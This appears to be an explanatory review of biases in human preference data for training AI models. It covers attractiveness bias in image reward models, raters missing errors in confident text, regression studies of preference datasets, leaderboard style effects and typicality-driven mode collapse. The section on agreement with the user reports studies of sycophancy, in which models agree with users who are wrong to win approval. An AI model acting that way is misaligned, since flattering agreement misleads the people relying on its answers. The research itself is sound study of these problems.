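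The 124 points do not measure the distortion in any real leaderboard. The researchers chose the faces to make the gap in attractiveness large, and real leaderboards include many prompts without faces. The reported standard error of 0.6 points is misleadingly small because it measures how much the result changes when the computer shuffles the order of the comparisons, not how much it would change with another 47 people.

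### Effects on reward models and generators

The researchers used editing software to change faces one attribute at a time, then scored the results with models rather than human raters. They started with 100 CelebA-HQ faces and altered each of 40 labelled attributes, such as "young", "wearing lipstick" or "attractive", by four different amounts. They scored the resulting 16,000 images with the generic caption "a photo of a face".

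The table shows how strongly the "attractive" edit correlated with each reward model's score, and where it ranked among the 40 attributes. MPS is the reward model trained on separate ratings for aesthetics, detail and match with the prompt.

| Reward model | Correlation with the "attractive" edit | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
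| MPS | 0.49 | 1 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

"Attractive" was not among the top five attributes for an aesthetic predictor or for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and is the starting point for several reward models. Neither of these scoring models had learned from preference pairs, which suggests that the lean towards attractive faces comes from the preference training. Detailed captions written by a language model weakened the correlation for most of the reward models and removed it for ImageReward, whose raters had the most specific instructions.

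The editing software may have changed more than the intended attribute, so the researchers also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five models trained partly on real images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in two separate collections of faces, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Among the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes, "attractive" was also the best predictor of the score in a regression that drops the weakest predictors first. The unedited photographs differ in ways other than attractiveness, but they avoid the main weakness of the edited images, and more attractive faces scored higher in both tests.

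Next, Mannering and colleagues tuned two image generators on scores from reward models. They used HPSv2.1 to tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open generator from 2022, and PickScore to tune a smaller face generator. After each round of training, a separate classifier estimated the attractiveness of 5,000 images. Estimated attractiveness rose for both generators, and the faces became younger and more often female. In the smaller generator, many faces that another classifier had labelled non-white also became white.

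One test used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which an image starts so that the finished image gets a higher score. After 20 adjustments using HPSv2.1, average attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for images from the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for images from SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and is supposed to give higher scores to images that match it, yet its scores rose as the faces matched the prompt less. In a smaller test with 300 images and three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male.

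These are true experiments on the generators, because the same generator ran with and without the reward model. The measurements are less certain. The attractiveness classifier agreed with human labels on 81% of photographs in a two-way test, and it may give lower scores to faces with generation errors, so some of the rise could come from tuning that repaired faces. Mannering and colleagues also noticed such repairs in their sample images. This explanation is less plausible for PixArt-α, which rendered the unattractive faces correctly before the adjustment. All the generators in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers found that at least 10 of the 18 open-weight models on the LMArena image leaderboard in August 2026 had received some preference tuning, but they did not test whether those models show the same drift.

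They also tried to remove the bias from the scores. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1.$$

The method chooses the two β values so that attractiveness predicts the corrected score as weakly as possible, while keeping that score close to the original. Across five generators and four reward models, correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. Setting the β values takes only 1,000 images per generator, but the correction relies entirely on the attractiveness classifier. If the classifier rates faces with fewer errors as more attractive, the correction removes some real quality from the score. It would also be wrong for a prompt that asks for an attractive face.

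### Confident and complex writing

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind with text, which tested whether a confident tone makes raters miss mistakes. Five language models of the time summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers gave them hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and also collected outputs without such instructions.

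Separate groups of raters on Prolific rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the researchers |
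|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Although their guidance was to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, crowd raters reported factual errors less often than the researchers did under every instruction, and less than a quarter as often for all but the cautious answers. The researchers found about twice as many errors in authoritative answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd reported more than three times as many in cautious answers as in authoritative ones. Complex language had little effect on how many errors the crowd reported.

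This design is stronger than the face study's because the researchers changed the tone themselves instead of comparing answers that happened to differ. But the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers' checks correct for some of this, but they covered only about 60 answers per instruction, so the error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% represent roughly six and 14 errors. The researchers who checked the answers had also proposed the hypothesis.

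Evidence on overall quality is weaker. Cautious answers received the lowest ratings, while authoritative and complex ones scored slightly above answers written without special instructions. Across all answers, quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show whether sounding confident made answers seem better or whether being better made them seem more confident. Raters also had to consider how "persuasive" an answer was when they judged its assertiveness, and good answers are usually more persuasive.

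Hosking and colleagues also found that raters have trouble judging one quality at a time. They included answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers should have scored lower for relevance but not for factual accuracy, which raters had to judge regardless of the prompt, yet raters marked them down for both. In another comparison, raters who had checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. Asking for detailed ratings first may therefore change the final choice. Mannering and colleagues explain the weaker face bias in ImageReward the same way.

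No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with human raters and newer models, so its error rates only show how things stood in 2023. Later work supports parts of the argument. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), people could tell how assertive an explanation was, but a computed measure of assertiveness barely correlated with the model's internal certainty (0.064). A confident tone therefore gave readers little information about whether the model was likely to be right.

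In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions and then saw a model's answer. Their accuracy rose to about 70% whether or not the model stated its confidence, but their average confidence rose to 85% when it did and 78% when it did not. These people were answering questions rather than rating outputs, so the result concerns trust more than preference. In a related result, the language models used as raters in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave confident interview answers an average score of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61.

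### Which attributes go with the overall verdict

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), researchers at MIT and the company Databricks, collected separate judgements of several features for the same pair of images instead of changing one feature. They used 14 open image generators and more than 40 raters, all AI researchers. For each pair, a rater compared the two images on aesthetics, visible artefacts, anatomy, style, composition and whether the requested objects were present, and then gave an overall verdict. Composition here means whether objects are in the positions the prompt specifies, not whether the picture is balanced.

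The overall verdict correlated strongly with every attribute, including aesthetics, except the presence of the requested objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that object presence may matter relatively little to people. Alternatively, both images may usually have contained the right objects, so raters had no difference to judge on that attribute.

These correlations do not show which attributes caused the verdict. One person gave all seven ratings for a pair, so a good first impression could have raised them all, as seems to have happened with the mismatched answers in Hosking and colleagues' study. Because each pair had only one rater, the researchers could check agreement between people only for whole generators. They compared a subset of the ratings with those of college students, and the correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 suggest that the results are not specific to AI researchers.

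The researchers also made sets of images that differ in one controlled attribute, including computer-rendered human bodies with possible or impossible joint angles. A human evaluator identified these correctly 78% of the time, while leading language models that can process images did little better than guessing. This shows that people can see the difference, but the researchers did not ask anyone which images they preferred.

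### Symmetry and balance in generated images

No published experiment appears to have changed the symmetry, centring or balance of a generated image and asked raters to choose between the versions. The closest evidence is in *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a reward model built from yes-or-no questions about an image. Paid annotators labelled 48,000 images, most or all of them generated, for many properties, including whether each was symmetrical, ordinary or asymmetrical. The researchers trained a model to answer the yes-or-no questions, then used its answers to predict people's choices in 44,000 preference pairs from the HPD and ImageReward datasets.

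Each "yes" adds a fixed weight to the reward. "Is the image symmetrical?" has a weight of 0.069 and "Does the image avoid asymmetry?" has 0.102. A symmetrical image gets both weights, so it scores 0.171 higher than an asymmetrical one, which gets neither. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the symmetrical image would win σ(0.171), or about 54%, of these comparisons if the images were otherwise equal, and just under 52% against an ordinary image. An image with a prominent main subject would win about 55% against one with an unclear subject. Avoiding an empty image has a much larger weight of 0.583, equivalent to a win rate of 64%.

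Matching the prompt has the largest weight, 2.354, but it is scored by a different model, so its weight isn't directly comparable with those of the yes-or-no questions. The simple correlation between prompt match and people's choices was 0.30, compared with 0.29 for avoiding a fragmented image.

A small preference for symmetry would fit the laboratory results, but the regression does not test for one. Symmetrical images may also be cleaner or match their prompts better, and the regression adjusts only for properties on the question list. The model that supplied the answers was right about symmetry only 71% to 80% of the time, which makes the estimate less reliable. Xu and colleagues also set negative weights to zero while fitting, so the regression could not have shown a dislike of symmetry. The question list did not cover balance or centring.

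The same regression gives a beautiful face a weight of zero, but this is weak evidence against Mannering and colleagues because the model's accuracy on the two questions about beautiful faces was only 57% and 66%. The annotators' scale also mixed looks with faults in the image, running from "very beautiful" down to "serious errors".

A direct test would need a measure of symmetry, but computed scores can be misleading. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), people without special instructions tended to give lower ratings to more symmetrical images. Some of those images scored as highly symmetrical because they had low contrast and few features, which left little that could differ between the two sides. An experimenter would therefore have to keep the amount of detail constant while changing the symmetry.

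## What regression finds in large preference datasets

Experiments that vary one feature at a time take effort, so they cover few of the features that might sway a rater. Researchers can instead search large existing preference datasets for biases without recruiting anyone. They describe how the two responses in each pair differ, then fit a regression that predicts the rater's choice from those differences.

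The usual tool is logistic regression. If $d_1$ to $d_n$ measure the differences between responses A and B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_1 d_1 + \dots + \beta_n d_n).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the gap in reward split into named features. Suppose $d_1$ is 1 when only A contains a bulleted list, −1 when only B does, and 0 otherwise. If the response with the list wins 60% of the time, the weight $\beta_1$ is about 0.4. But responses with lists may also be longer. If raters care only about length, adding the difference in length as $d_2$ would bring $\beta_1$ down to about zero.

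### Letting software propose the features

A researcher who chooses the features in advance can only find biases that someone already suspects. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extracted the features from the responses. They studied seven datasets, leaving out non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, where correctness might decide which response people prefer.

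Their method starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting response B's numbers from response A's describes how the two differ, but people can't interpret the result. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to compress the difference into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the original from them. On average, only four of the 32 are nonzero for a given pair, which pushes each number towards representing a single recognisable kind of difference. A number is positive when A has more of that feature and negative when B does.

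Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times with different samples. A second model then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the best description only if the second model's answers correlate significantly with the autoencoder's values. About 20 of the 32 features pass in an average dataset.

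The analysis uses the raters' choices only in the last step, when a logistic regression for each feature predicts the choice from the feature's value and the difference in word count. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate, which is the predicted win rate of responses with more of the feature minus that of responses with less, at equal length. A change of −31 points means that responses with more of the feature win about 34.5% of these comparisons and the alternatives win 65.5%.

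The paper calls the differences between responses measurable preferences, because a dataset can only reveal a preference about something that varies within its pairs. If both responses in every pair use emojis, for example, the labels can't reveal even a strong preference for emojis. Expressed preferences are the features that predict the choice.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the regression results depend on where the responses come from. Raters for both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values. These differ less in style and more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. If regression finds no effect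 for a feature in either dataset, the reason may therefore be only that the responses varied too little in that feature to test it.

### Effects on win rate

The table lists some of the effects in five datasets. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. Anthropic built HH-RLHF from the choices of crowdworkers who compared responses from its assistants. The Reddit dataset contains forum comments and treats upvotes as choices, so it shows what forum readers like rather than how raters judge a model.

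| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (Markdown) | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, concrete suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 | 10% |
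| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

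Some of these effects are not preference biases, because a direct answer is usually better and a list can be useful. One Community Alignment rater chose a list of stops for a bike tour because it made the route easier to follow. In another comparison a list may add nothing, but the regression averages over both cases.

Raters were less likely to prefer hedged responses in LMArena and responses that expressed uncertainty in HH-RLHF. These results fit the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings. In PRISM, responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering lost 10 points, but those that asserted definitive opinions also lost 8.

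Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the features predict choices. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case in which A won higher than a random case in which B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across the five datasets, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. In LMArena, a short list of describable features predicted choices almost as well as the reward model (0.700 against 0.716). In HH-RLHF, the features did much worse than the reward model (0.587 against 0.789), perhaps partly because the method uses only the responses and so can't account for whether a response suits its prompt.

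Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, which allowed another check. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This supports the feature descriptions more than the estimated effects, because a match counted even if the rater liked something described as absent.

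*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) instead uses a language model to compress the choices into a short list of written principles from which it can reconstruct the labels. Movva and colleagues compared the top 10 features from their method with the top 10 principles from this one in each of five datasets. With length held fixed, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader and missed the preference for Markdown in LMArena.

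### Datasets that contradict one another

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in the table don't match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose a set of general features and had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for each of these features.

Raters favoured direct answers and structured formatting fairly consistently, but many other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM raters disliked it, and this was the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit readers favoured comments that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment raters disliked such responses. HH-RLHF raters preferred responses that deflected unethical requests, whereas LMArena users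 voted against refusals.

These contradictions could arise even if the people had the same tastes. Someone who asks LMArena for a risqué story wants the story, whereas a crowdworker may be testing whether an assistant can resist a bad request. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and available responses. Whatever their cause, the contradictions matter for training because developers often mix datasets, so opposite preferences can cancel out or produce a compromise that suits neither group.

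Raters within one dataset also disagree. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate separate weights for each person. The weights for prose over lists averaged −0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.42, nearly twice the spread of any other feature. By this estimate, about 18% of raters prefer prose, even though raters overall strongly prefer lists. This preference also varied with age, gender and education, and some content preferences varied between countries.

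### Length and formatting

Movva and colleagues control for response length because raters in many datasets favour longer responses. Without this control, features that are effectively measures of length appear among the preferences the regression finds.

Chosen and rejected texts can differ little in average length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that chosen texts in HH-RLHF average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, about three words fewer. Both averages appear to include the conversation the two replies share, so the replies themselves differ by more than the 1.7% these totals imply. Opposite preferences can also cancel out in an average. Raters may want more detail when the user asks for advice, but a short refusal when the request is harmful.

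Oprea and Bâra found that sentiment and politeness barely correlated with choices either. However, adding response length as an input to their best reward model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.77, and also adding toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt raised it to 0.84. They conclude that features with weak effects on their own can matter in combination. Their measure of refusals looks unreliable, since it flagged 72% to 73% of both chosen and rejected texts.

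Length has a more visible effect on leaderboards. A chatbot can climb LMArena's ranking by writing in a style that users like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asks why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude lower than people's experience of it suggested. The researchers controlled for length and Markdown, and the ranking changed. The standard way to make such an adjustment is to add style to the Bradley-Terry model:

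$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big).$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $s_A$ and $s_B$ describe the style of their answers, and γ is the weight of style. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. Suppose two chatbots are equally strong, but one writes longer answers and the extra length is worth 0.25 reward units. The chatbot with longer answers would win 56% of comparisons between the two, which would put it about 43 Elo points ahead in an unadjusted ranking and level with the other in the adjusted one.

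Arena, the company that now runs the site, reports that length was the dominant style factor and that Markdown had much smaller effects. This result is not directly comparable with the 19 points that Movva and colleagues found for Markdown on the same site at equal length, because the two analyses measure different things. LMSYS entered individual formatting elements into one regression along with length, whereas the autoencoder's feature covers headings, lists and bold text together, and may also pick up the clearer organisation that comes with them. Movva and colleagues also used later votes and left out questions with objectively correct answers.

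Later adjustments covered more features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. A slow answer may lose votes even if its text is better, so bias can come from the website as well as the response.

Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. Arena acknowledges that its sentiment analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. Likewise, a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. The adjusted ranking estimates which chatbot would win if both wrote in the same style, but one chatbot may be better partly because it writes more when more detail is useful.

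### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people favour it. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. They coded each feature as 1, −1 or 0 and fitted a logistic regression to people's choices, estimating all the weights together.

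The regression predicted 71.3% of choices in data held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. With the others held equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Truthfulness also raised the chance of being chosen. In a separate test, people tended to prefer truthful responses to convincing ones that confirmed a misconception, but not reliably.

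This result is harder to interpret because agreeing with a user is often right. GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user, but not whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model assess whether the user's claim was valid and rate each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the chosen response was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The last column is calculated from the other figures and leaves out ties.

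| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The gap in favour of the response that agreed more was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and LMArena and 4 in Community Alignment. But for invalid claims about morality and relationships, it was 23.4 points in LMArena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the response that agreed less.

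Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. The LMArena result is still compatible with a narrower version of that claim. The gap in Community Alignment is small partly because of ties, where both responses agree equally and raters cannot favor the more agreeable one, but it remains small when ties are excluded. Two of the researchers had helped build that dataset. The gaps are not adjusted for length or other features, so the more agreeable response may have won for another reason.

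### Features that did not cause the choice

Raters in Community Alignment strongly disfavoured responses that promoted sustainability, probably because the alternatives better answered the question. Movva and colleagues arrived at this explanation by reading the examples. When a user asked what to wear to a formal event, for instance, one response suggested elegant outfits and the other urged the user to rent or buy second-hand. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

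Irrelevance alone could produce an effect of this size. Suppose raters care only about relevance, and when two responses differ in relevance, they choose the more relevant one 80% of the time. If the response about sustainability is less relevant in 60% of pairs and equally relevant in the rest, it wins 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 32% of comparisons. The other response wins 68%, a gap of 36 points, which is close to the 34 the regression found.

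Including relevance in the regression would help, but only as far as the measure of relevance is accurate. Sharma and colleagues tested how much a missing feature could matter by removing their 23 features one at a time and refitting the regression. The estimates changed somewhat, but the overall pattern held. This suggests that missing features similar to the measured ones probably don't affect the pattern much, but other kinds of missing features still could. The test also doesn't correct GPT-4's mistakes in labelling the features.

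The same ambiguity affects reward models. If responses about sustainability are nearly always off topic in the training pairs, a reward that penalises sustainability fits the labels about as well as one that penalises irrelevance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain that many reward functions can fit the same preference data and a larger sample does not solve the problem. The two rewards differ only on a new kind of prompt, such as a request for ways to reduce household waste, where the first would penalise what the user wants. A feature can therefore affect the generator even if it never influenced a rater, and further training can strengthen that effect, as happens with length.

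Movva and colleagues showed how strongly a reward model depends on such labels by changing some of them. They took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which one response most clearly refused a request and the other usually supplied unsafe content. Users had almost always chosen the unsafe response, so the researchers swapped the labels to favor the refusal. They trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Accuracy on its safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), while performance on other tasks did not change significantly. This result holds whether users disliked refusals in themselves or just wanted the story they had asked for.

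The number of altered pairs was small relative to the two LMArena releases, which held about 240,000 comparisons before filtering. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to formatting, finding that less than 1% biased data is enough to create a significant bias.

When Movva and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard's Elo scores with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, presumably because Claude had lost many of its original comparisons by refusing requests.

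## The preference for typical text and the loss of variety

Tuned language models tend to give less varied answers than the base models they came from. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tuned model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and produced the same pun about a mugging each time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a central cause of this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good outputs. The effects of mere exposure and processing fluency give some reason to expect such a bias, but the laboratory experiments on them did not involve chatbot answers, so Zhang and colleagues looked for it in preference data.

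### A reward for being typical

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Base models learn from an enormous amount of text, so Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probability to measure how typical a response is. They write the reward as

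$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true usefulness of response y to prompt x, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the base model. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The weight α measures the bias toward typical text and is zero if there is none. If α is positive, raters choose the more typical of two equally useful responses more than half the time.

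To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They used logistic regression to predict which response had the higher helpfulness score from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was more typical by one standard deviation of these differences had about a 59% chance of having the higher helpfulness score. A second regression on all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, gave slightly smaller estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

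Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response had the higher probability under five base models. The share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. It was lowest for human judgements of summaries, at 51.6% to 56.4%. Sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure is compatible with no bias. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4 and so gives no direct evidence about people. Zhang and colleagues did not match the responses for correctness in these checks, so the preferred ones may simply have been more accurate.

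### From a small preference to a narrow model

The effect of α on a tuned generator follows from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, the generator's probabilities π(y) must add up to one. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so its derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same constant c for every response:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c.$$

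Solving for π(y) recovers the formula for the ideal generator, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where ∝ means "proportional to". *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a similar proof and notes that this solution gives a nonzero probability to every response the frozen copy could produce. In this theory, mode collapse therefore makes alternatives rare but not impossible.

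The next step is to insert the reward with the typicality term. Since $e^{k \log p} = p^k$, that term becomes a power of the base probability:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta} \cdot e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 2, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum of 0.38 gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

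| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that two requests give the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| α equal to β (γ = 2) | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 50% |
| α four times β (γ = 5) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 85% |

A large enough difference in usefulness can still outweigh typicality. With β at 0.1 and γ at 2, joke C would have to be about 0.18 reward units more useful than joke A to become equally likely, compared with 0.09 without the bias.

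The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, needs converting before it goes into this formula, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, γ is then only about 1.06, which would hardly change the odds of the three jokes. The unconverted estimate would give a γ of 6.7.

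The fitted preference could still strongly affect long responses, whose total probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. In the HelpSteer fit with Llama, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other had odds of 1.42 to 1 of getting the higher helpfulness score. With β at 0.1, tuning would multiply its odds of appearing, relative to the other response, by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. The estimate therefore supports a γ above 1 but does not give a single value for it.

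The formula also assumes that the base model used to measure typicality is the same model as the frozen copy in the penalty. Usually, though, the copy has already been trained on example answers. The tuned model would then still favour typical text, but its probabilities would no longer be an exact power of the copy's.

### Typical text may also be better text

Two answers matched for correctness can still differ in clarity, completeness and how closely they fit what the user asked. If clear writing is also easier to predict, a positive α may partly measure clarity.

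Length could have a similar effect, because the regression did not adjust for it. The opening words of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so longer texts tend to have a higher average probability per token. Raters also often favour longer answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) describe an extreme case in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, where a one-word story, "Silence", looked very unpredictable. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story. Zhang and colleagues' measure also accounts for the prompt, but this may not remove all of the effect of length.

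Very improbable text is also often faulty. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. Raters who merely avoid garbled answers could therefore produce a positive α even if they don't prefer clichés. A single weight α also can't describe a preference that rises and then falls as text becomes more probable.

Training can also improve the quality of a model's writing while reducing its variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3. For creative writing prompts, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the tuned models. But another language model judged the tuned stories better in more than 97% of comparisons. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that tuned models'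 stories are also more predictable. A dataset that mixes rough and polished text could therefore show a preference for typicality even if raters only wanted the better writing.

If preference data train a model to favour predictable writing, the model might also favour it when judging other texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two open model families of 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models compared 200 pairs of stories. When they were asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point above its base model's. The study used only ten writing prompts, and its results are still consistent with an increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. This is weak evidence against a strong bias in the training data, because small models may fail to learn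 a preference that the data contain.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the experiment needed to separate typicality from quality, in which raters would compare conventional and unconventional wordings of the same answer, with content and clarity held fixed.

### Other explanations for the loss of variety

Much of the narrowing occurs during supervised fine-tuning, when models are trained on example answers, before any training on preference pairs. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, measured by how much responses to the same prompt differ in meaning. The Tulu 3 figures, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results, cover only poems, while those from Karouzos and colleagues are averages across 15 tasks.

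| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 70B | −54% | −22% | not reported as a number |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |

In Tulu 3, about 71% of the variety lost by the end of DPO was lost during supervised fine-tuning. Typicality bias in preference pairs can't directly explain this part of the loss, although the bias could have entered through example answers written by models that had already been preference-tuned.

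Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the range of example answers a model learns from affects how much variety it keeps. Olmo 3 Think learned from reasoning written by two other models and lost more variety than Olmo 3 Instruct, which learned from more sources. But Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

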